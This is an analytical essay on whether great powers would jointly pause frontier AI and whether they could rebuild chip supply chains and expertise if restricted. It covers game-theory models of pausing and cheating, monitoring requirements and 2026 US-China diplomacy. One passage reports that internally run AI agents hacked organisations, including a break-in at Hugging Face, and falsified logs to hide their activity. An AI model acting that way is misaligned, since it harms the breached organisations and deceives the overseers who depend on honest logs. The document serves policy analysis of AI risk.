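# Whether Great Powers Would Agree to Pause AI Together, and Whether They Could Rebuild Chips and Expertise if Restricted

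## The claim and what it depends on

An AI pause is an agreed halt to training or developing AI systems beyond a stated level, while existing systems stay in use. Most people who want one worry that developers might not be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. A pause would give researchers time to learn how to build such systems safely. Proposals differ a lot in who would stop, for how long and at what level, but nearly all face the same geopolitical objection.

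Sceptics argue that there is minimal chance the superpowers (the United States and China, the two countries with large AI industries) would both agree to a meaningful pause at the same time. They also argue that nobody could force a pause on a superpower that refused, because it would train new AI experts, build its own chipmaking equipment and build plenty of spare capacity. Defenders of a pause point to the long effort to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but sceptics reply that Iran is not a superpower.

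Gerald Monroe, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case but puts more weight on cheating. He expects every party to claim compliance while violating the agreement. In his view, the US government would never audit its secret national laboratories, and China would never check anything. He also thinks AI brings benefits too quickly for restraint to last, since a society that held back would grow poorer relative to one that didn't. But he accepts that pauses and multilateral agreements can slow development.

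The opposing case is that a pause is feasible, even if great powers are unlikely to agree to one. The argument is roughly that advanced chips depend on machines that very few companies can build, that few enough people do frontier AI work (work on the most capable systems of the day) for intelligence agencies to watch them, and that great powers already interfere abroad when they see a serious threat to national security. On this view, a pause would be more like nuclear licensing than a ban, since building a new reactor is legal but approval can take decades. The claim about watching people seems the weakest, because surveillance achieves little unless intelligence agencies can tell which research matters, and they may lack the technical competence to do that.

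Sceptics can also point to history. Of about twenty major kinds of weapon, from bronze arms to stealth aircraft, states gave up perhaps one (self-replicating biological weapons) out of concern for its long-term effects. That suggests odds of about 5 percent. This estimate is very crude, because the list could as easily have ten entries or fifty, and it includes weapons, such as muskets, that nobody thought might kill everyone.

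Even if the chance of a pause is only 5 percent, it may still be worth pursuing. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving if there is a slowdown and a 2 percent chance if there is a race. Then each percentage point of probability shifted from a race to a slowdown raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.48 points. If the chance of surviving a race is 45 percent instead, the same shift adds only 0.05 points. So some apparent disagreement about China comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

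The objection bundles together several claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- At least one great power (the United States, China or Russia) would refuse to sign on any realistic terms.
- If they all signed, they couldn't check that the others had stopped.
- A restricted superpower could replace foreign chipmaking machines.
- It could use those machines to make enough good chips.
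- It could train its own experts.
- It could hold spare capacity, such as stockpiled chips or idle data centres, and so restart quickly.
- Smaller states could do little of this, so success in restricting them says little about a superpower.

A pause could fail even if only some of these claims are true. If a superpower refuses to sign, a voluntary agreement is impossible, and the main question becomes whether that country could replace restricted chips and expertise, since that determines how well other countries could restrict it. If both superpowers sign, checking compliance matters more, and spare capacity matters because it shortens the time a cheater needs.

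### Who would pause

People who argue about "a pause" often mean different things by it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, reports that the participants couldn't agree on what the word meant. They came closer to agreeing that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above some level, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and allow smaller ones. (Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI, or the amount of calculation they supply.) Developers have long since passed the GPT-4 level.

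The number of countries that join a pause makes a large difference. In a unilateral pause, one government restrains its own industry while its rivals carry on. Monroe objects that this would free TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to produce for the countries that hadn't paused.

When two powers pause AI together, their incentives change because neither loses ground to the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines one such proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Under the paper's assumptions, both countries are better off, though each still has a reason to advance secretly.

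A pause by all major powers would also have to include Russia and other capable states. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with a coalition and apply export controls (legal limits on selling chips, machines or know-how abroad) to countries that stay out. The paper identifies countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects in member countries as the two main threats to it.

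Most advocates ask for a mutual or worldwide pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which the supporter keeps proposing a bilateral deal while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. The piece also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, who envisions company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Nobody would have to pause alone, because each commitment would take effect only if the others joined. That weakens the "all at once" part of the objection, but it doesn't give any government a reason to want the deal.

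PauseAI (2025), an activist group, wrote in its proposal for a pause that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States. It also concedes that no country can be expected to risk its competitive advantage for long while others keep training models, so it wants a treaty signed by every UN member state. The group seems to welcome a unilateral start without expecting it to last. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post, summarises another proposal, for a treaty that would need fewer members. The treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development when risks are unacceptable, and would need the United States and China to be effective.

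Whether the parties would agree also depends on which activities the pause covers. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept a verifiable pause today because it is behind in chips, but that a pause on training alone would be too risky for the United States because it would let China catch up in chipmaking. Another reader replies that American spending on chips would probably continue during a pause too. The dispute is about how quickly each side can build, and a treaty could partly avoid it by covering chip production.

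### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means running data through the model, measuring how far the output falls from the target, changing the numbers slightly, and repeating this a vast number of times. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real run. At that lower rate, an illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip almost 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months.

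Those chips have to exchange results continually during training. Besides a fast processor, an AI chip therefore needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data, and fast links to the other chips. Monroe argues that a million consumer graphics cards could match 10,000 H100s in raw calculation but could not replace them, because each card would sit idle waiting for data to cross the network. That seems right for cards scattered across people's homes. It is less certain for a handful of medium-sized data centres, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats training spread across sites as a likely problem for anyone checking an agreement.

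Running a finished model also takes chips, often the same ones used for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a halt in which companies stop research on more capable systems but can keep serving existing models. Data centres would therefore keep their chips during such a pause, and a country that wanted to resume training would already own much of the hardware.

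### From chip design to data centre

No country makes a frontier AI chip from start to finish. A company designs the chip using specialised software and sends the design to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab uses lithography machines to print the circuit patterns with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer patterns in one exposure than the deep ultraviolet light used in older machines. Other factories make the memory, a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor, and a data-centre operator installs the finished chips by the thousand.

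| Step | Main suppliers | Leading country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea |
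| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Large cloud and AI companies | United States |

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the broad division of labour, in which most designers are American and most manufacturers are Asian. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies the software and materials firms.

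The most useful source for market shares is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. It reports that ASML holds 100 percent of the market for EUV lithography, TSMC about 90 percent for advanced packaging, and a single company about 86 percent for AI processors. The top three design-software firms hold 74 percent of their market, and the largest HBM maker holds about 57 percent of the HBM market. The study also puts 92 percent of leading-edge processor manufacturing in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and deserves less trust than the others. The general picture isn't in much doubt, though, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

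China leads none of these steps, and the United States leads only some of them. The United States has leverage over China largely because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have cooperated with it. It also depends on these countries itself, so it would be hurt if they cut off its supplies.

Concentration also makes production easier to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking every new chip from the fab through packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the chip supply chain, where many steps have only one manufacturer, with nuclear trade, where each controlled dual-use item has between 6 and 59. This comparison supports monitoring the existing chip chain,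 but it does not cover a second chain that a superpower might build inside its own borders.

Building a second chip supply chain would take more than buying or copying machines. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay by an advocate of doing so, argues that no single TSMC employee holds the knowledge needed to make the most advanced chips, and that this is why the company has withstood determined Chinese industrial espionage. If so, hiring away a few hundred engineers wouldn't reproduce TSMC, though it would help. A large country can also gain its own experience by running fabs poorly for several years until it learns to run them well.

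### Stopping a country and delaying it

"A superpower cannot be stopped" is probably true if stopping means preventing it from ever making advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. That doesn't show that a rich and determined state couldn't build another. The same paper warns that controls give their targets a reason to smuggle, to find training methods that use less compute and to develop domestic supply chains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls lose leverage if manufacturing becomes less concentrated.

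Restrictions only have to keep a country from rebuilding for longer than the pause has to last, not permanently. Plan A's pause runs for five years, so a restriction that kept a refusing power from getting the necessary chips for seven years would be long enough. That requirement is harder to meet under the draft superintelligence treaty, because its restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and nobody knows how long that would take.

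The delay is hard to estimate for two reasons. First, a country can start working on replacements before a pause begins. If rebuilding takes twelve years and a country is six years into it when the pause starts, six years of delay remain, and China has been working on its own chipmaking machines for some time. Second, replacement can be partial. A country might soon make some chips at home, but slower ones, or with a low yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work), and so have a fraction of the compute it would otherwise have had. Whether that fraction is enough depends on how much compute the forbidden system requires, and better training methods tend to lower that amount over time.

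## The incentives to sign a pause and to cheat on it

A government deciding whether to sign a pause would compare it with the likely alternative, a race. After signing, it could also compare keeping the pause with secretly breaking it.

The economist Li Gan studies the decisions to sign a pause and to cheat on it in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose to pause or advance. They cooperate if both pause and race if both advance. If only one advances, it achieves a breakout, which is a secret or sudden return to forbidden development.

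Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one breaks out by developing AI while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither develops AI, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one breaks out, its payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the country that pauses gets 0.6. These inputs are illustrative, and the values of survival and control are not based on evidence.

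| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the leader does better by advancing whether the follower pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The follower faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although both could have had 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result holds for any payoffs where breakout beats cooperation, cooperation beats a race, and a race beats waiting while the other side advances.

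### Whether breakout really beats cooperation

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this ranking is wrong for superintelligence, and that a country that could advance while its rival stayed paused would still prefer that neither did. Racing to build superintelligence only makes sense if it could overpower a rival superpower, including its nuclear weapons. But a system that powerful could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. A race might also provoke the rival to attack before the project was finished, and whoever controlled the winning system could overturn their own government.

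This produces an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The table compares their illustrative payoffs with Gan's. (Their printed table fits their description only if the second country's payoff comes first in each pair.)

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) | Assurance game (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 10 |
| It advances while its rival pauses | 3.2 | 2 |
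| Both advance | 1.0 | 1 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 | 0 |

In the assurance game, each country wants to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. With the payoffs in the table, a country does better to pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than one in nine. If a mutual pause were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to one in two. So verification (the means of checking that others keep an agreement) can be adequate even if it is far from perfect, provided that both governments think a mutual pause is much better than racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about companies, adds that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also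 solve an assurance game.

Fear of superintelligence isn't enough by itself to make a state pause, though. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If verification cut that 20 percent to below 10 percent, the United States would do better to pause.

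Sceptics of a pause usually assume something like the prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign and then cheat, while the rule of law makes American companies comply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are closer to the assurance view. They think a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Some advocates of a pause find even the assurance game too pessimistic, because they think a government that understood the danger would stop its own companies whatever its rival did.

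All three views can come out of one model with different inputs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, measure the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely. They assume that a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the preprint plots, its formulas work out as follows:

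- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

At the higher level of uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country that doubts it can win a sprint has less reason to start one. Human extinction would presumably be more than nine times as bad as supremacy is good, so these results seem to favour a pause. But a pause is attractive in the model because paused countries still compete to build superintelligence with maximum safety and one of them eventually wins, which a real pause would not guarantee.

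The result also depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control. These show concern, but none required a government to give up much. The two superpowers may disagree about the danger. If one thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and the other thinks it is in an assurance game, the first will want to break the pause, and the second will race if it realises this. A mutual pause without monitoring therefore requires both to fear the danger and each to know that the other does.

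The games so far involve a single choice, but governments would choose repeatedly while watching each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both can be equilibria. When the risk is high, the racing strategy studied in the paper is no longer an equilibrium, but the restrained one still is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

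If the two firms start level with safety research, they do better keeping to its pace than racing once the annual risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. For example, if full-speed development raises profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves half as fast, the risk has to reach about 10 percent a year. That's a high bar, but these firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

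### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan assumes the prisoner's dilemma, the harder case for a pause, and asks whether monitoring could make a pause hold. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. The level, *m*, is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if one country were secretly advancing. The response window, *w*, is the number of months the other country has to detect a breakout and respond before the breakout becomes decisive.

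The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). After a timely finding, the rival restarts and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Deterrence:** cheating must pay no more than the 2.5 from cooperating. This requires e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.
- **Participation:** monitoring must cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so *m* ≤ 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

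At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, so *w* is 12 and deterring cheating requires about 0.032 findings a month. Each country loses about 0.86 as a result and keeps 1.64, which is still better than a race.

That level of monitoring is enough to make cheating unattractive, but it has only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Defence ministries would probably want better odds. By the same formula, reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, roughly 3.5 times the highest rate that either country would pay for.

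Deterrence also fails if the rival wouldn't restart after discovering a breakout. In the example it would, because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. But greater danger can reverse this. Gan's scenario of AI development has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race, so the prospect of discovery doesn't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and at the baseline monitoring cost the pause then holds only until month 10.4. So a government that is very frightened of superintelligence has more reason to sign, but may find it harder to deter a less frightened rival.

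### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding compute. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only every year, because doubling it takes four times the compute. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute, so it needs less time to catch a leader that is still pausing. The capability gap doesn't change while both comply, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has.

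| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Both conditions can hold only while the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold until month 31.8, when the game ends because the example's 36-month pause has less time left than a cheater would need. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would sign.

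A slow response also makes the last workable date earlier. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Compute doubling every three months instead of six has the same effect. An agreement could postpone the date to month 25.5 by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable. Limiting the growth of compute should help more directly, because without that growth the catch-up time wouldn't fall. That adds to the case for a treaty that covers chip production.

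### What happens when the follower has its own chips

The follower in the baseline is weak. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and its own research is equivalent to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. These ideas help less as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A follower with more chips doesn't slow down in the same way.

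Gan keeps the six-month lag but makes the follower less dependent on the leader. The compute shares in the middle rows below are approximations, calculated by squaring the paper's figures for relative research capacity.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
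| About 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| About 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, which would let a pause with such a follower begin, but by the paper's formula it would last only about five months. So if China became self-sufficient in chips, it would be harder to hold to a pause it had signed. The baseline probably already makes a pause with China look too easy, since Chinese companies train their own competitive models and 1.7 percent seems too low.

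These dates shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the model's payoffs are assumed and it has only two players, who make one round of decisions at a time. Monitoring never raises a false alarm. The model includes the financial cost of inspections but not the risk that they reveal military secrets, which is a serious omission. Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two countries could sign a workable agreement and still race because each expects the other to.

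In the model, a follower that overtakes the frozen leader also wins something decisive. But in the baseline simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. If finishing first is what counts, the follower gains much less by breaking out than it does in the game, and should be easier to deter. The general result that growing compute shortens the time to respond seems much more reliable than the specific estimate of month 18.9.

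### What the leader and the follower gain from a freeze

A freeze gives the leader time for safety research and removes the risk that it will lose its lead, but the leader gives up the chance to turn that lead into supremacy. A freeze also protects the follower from a rival that might otherwise dominate it, but the follower stays second for as long as the pause lasts.

How much the follower gains depends on how well it would do in a race. If the leader would get 55 percent of strategic control after a race instead of 50 percent, Gan's last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. The follower's share of control in a pause also falls, while the reward for a successful breakout stays the same. If the follower would get 55 percent instead, the pause holds until month 25.7.

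In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower is also less willing to pause than the leader. If uncertainty is again at the lower level, a leader that would win 88 percent of the time when both sides made the same choice would pause, even against a racing follower, once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win was good. The follower would keep racing, even against a paused leader, until catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

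Dodge and Hochberg argue, by contrast, that China likes AI arms control because it is behind. These claims are compatible, since a follower has good reason to want the leader to stop and much less reason to stop itself. Chinese support for controls in general would therefore be weak evidence that China would keep to a pause. It would also be weak evidence that China planned to cheat, because a follower that feared the leader's superintelligence would support controls too.

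The terms of a pause could change these incentives. A freeze holds each country at its current level, while a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. A ceiling should therefore appeal more to China, and less to the United States, than a freeze would. It resembles the restrained strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the follower always races while the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety research. A leader might accept this if it were worried enough about disaster, but an American government would have to let China close the gap without responding.

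Waiting for that worry to develop could leave too little time to negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which people played governments and companies in AI races. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, races often led to last-minute negotiations, which usually failed under time pressure. Role-playing is weak evidence about real governments, but these results fit the models, in which a shorter response window makes an agreement harder to support.

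### Adding a third or fourth power

Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder, though their model has only two. This may be because, under Gan's conditions, the country most tempted to cheat sets the minimum level of monitoring, and the country that gains least from the agreement sets the maximum. If the same conditions applied to a larger group, each new member could narrow that range by raising the minimum or lowering the maximum, but could widen it only by changing the payoffs or sharing the cost.

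Trust also gets harder as more countries join. If each other member has an independent 90 percent chance of complying, a country in a two-party pause faces a 10 percent chance that the other is cheating. The chance that at least one other member is cheating rises to 19 percent with three parties and 27 percent with four. One country's cheating could also lead the rest to resume development, since each would have to consider whether the others would do so in response.

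At the start, a pause needs to include only the countries that could reach the forbidden level before it ends. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are best placed to build superintelligence and that China may be able to compete. Roussel and colleagues cite the concentration of compute and talent to justify their two-player model. Neither paper gives chip counts by country.

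Whether a pause can leave out other countries depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a country is two years behind, has 10 percent of the leader's compute, adds chips at the same rate as the leader and gets no ideas from abroad. By Gan's formula, it would take about 21 months to catch a leader that has paused, or about 37 months with 1 percent of the compute. Published or stolen research would shorten both times, and limits on chip sales would lengthen them. So a two-year pause might need only the United States and China, while a five-year pause would probably need agreements with, or restrictions on, several other states.

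Unlike China, Russia lacks a large AI industry, so its refusal to sign wouldn't by itself put superintelligence within reach. But Katzke and Futerman note that a nuclear-armed rival, such as Russia or China, might see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. Russia therefore has a reason to want a pause even if it can't compete, though it could still undermine one by hosting chips for someone else. The countries that supply chipmaking machines, memory and processors matter more than Russia in the short run, because they would have to help enforce any limits on compute.

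### Whether military demand rules out a pause

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that voluntary industry pauses cannot change this. Its examples include cyberweapons that could destroy a country's infrastructure, sensors that could find nuclear submarines, and missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. It also describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military research. If the paper is right, a pause would stop armed forces from developing the technology they most want.

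This is a good objection to a pause that companies arrange among themselves, since a government could simply fund the work elsewhere. It applies less clearly to an agreement between governments. Each military would like these weapons, but would also badly want its rival not to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to want to deny them to rivals enough to threaten to sabotage each other's projects. A mutual pause would serve the same aim, probably with less risk than sabotage.

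Gan's formulas allow a rough test of whether stronger military demand would prevent a pause, though the paper doesn't run this case. If strategic control is worth 8 to each country instead of 4, the critical window rises from 6.89 to about 8.9 months, so the pause holds until about month 11 instead of month 18.9. But if control is worth 16, the critical window falls back to about 7.5 months, because each country's half share is so valuable that it will spend much more on monitoring to avoid losing it in a catastrophe. These results assume that control can be divided and that the price of monitoring stays the same, so they don't show that a pause would hold under intense military rivalry. They do suggest that stronger military demand wouldn't automatically prevent one.

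Militaries could also keep using existing models for planning, intelligence and cyber operations during a pause, and could probably keep developing drones and other narrow systems. Katzke and Futerman would deal with such systems in separate agreements, since they think a treaty covering all AI would fail. A pause would conflict with military interests mainly over weapons that need more capable general systems than anyone has yet, and it is uncertain whether those weapons would work. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But they add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis, and the same fears could keep a military programme running.

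Dodge and Hochberg raise a more difficult objection: the same model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins, so a government can't give up the military uses without giving up the economic ones. They put the chance of a treaty limiting cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They give little argument for that estimate, which appears in a part of the article that, according to a footnote, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote. Their objection still matters, because a general-purpose system gives governments both military and economic reasons to keep going. A limit on very large training runs would avoid the need to tell military work from civilian work, but governments would still have to give up future economic gains. Whether they'd accept that depends mainly on how likely they think the next system is to escape their control.

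## What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have said and agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on developing it. President Donald Trump had repeatedly refused to slow American companies down, while Chinese officials had called for AI to stay under human control without saying whether China would pause development. Russia joined the other two at a summit in November but isn't part of their AI talks.

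### Calls for a slowdown in the United States

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, disclosed that models they were running internally had hacked other organisations. In one case, according to VOA, citing Reuters, nearly 700 autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Both companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

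In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back international efforts to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. They fear that this process could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. But according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the letter does not define a method of pacing, and neither company had begun a formal pause by early September. Anthropic wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which would spare it from stopping alone.

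Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September, proposing independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordinated safety standards among developers, and international cooperation. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he wanted to slow development enough for safety work to keep up, not to halt it, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. Amodei thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months if researchers didn't slow down.

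He also argued that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. But he wanted the United States to keep its lead and continue restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. These terms would be awkward to offer China, which would give up its chance to catch up while the restrictions holding it back stayed in place.

The US government had already rejected a pause. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Six days later, Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

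The administration has nonetheless restrained AI companies at home. The Center for American Progress describes a de facto secret licensing system, under which export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. So the government is willing to intervene when it sees a danger, but these measures apply to the release of models, not their training, and the July incidents involved models that companies were running internally.

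### The Washington summit in September

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first round of AI talks shortly before the Washington summit. The United States had reportedly suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

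At the summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House confirmed both agreements in a fact sheet, and the Chinese foreign ministry did so in a readout that, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, formed part of an eight-point consensus. Neither agreement restricts what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

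The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The name therefore doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it still calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

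Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's public remarks were more cautious. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as saying that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

On 26 September, after Xi had left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the American lead was a year or more and that he didn't want to open up the technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

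Trump and Bessent give different reasons for refusing a pause. Bessent's objection would lose much of its force if China agreed to stop and the United States could check that it had. That is roughly how a government would reason in an assurance game, where each country prefers to pause if it expects the other to, although a government that planned to race anyway could raise the same objection. Trump objects that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead. That is a good argument against a unilateral slowdown, but a mutual freeze would preserve the lead, at least in theory. Trump seems to want more than that, since he said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". If he means it, proof that China would comply might not be enough to change his mind.

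### The Shenzhen summit in November

Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to keep competing, but wanted them to share testing methods and have a direct way to alert each other, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Both governments could work on these problems without either slowing its AI development.

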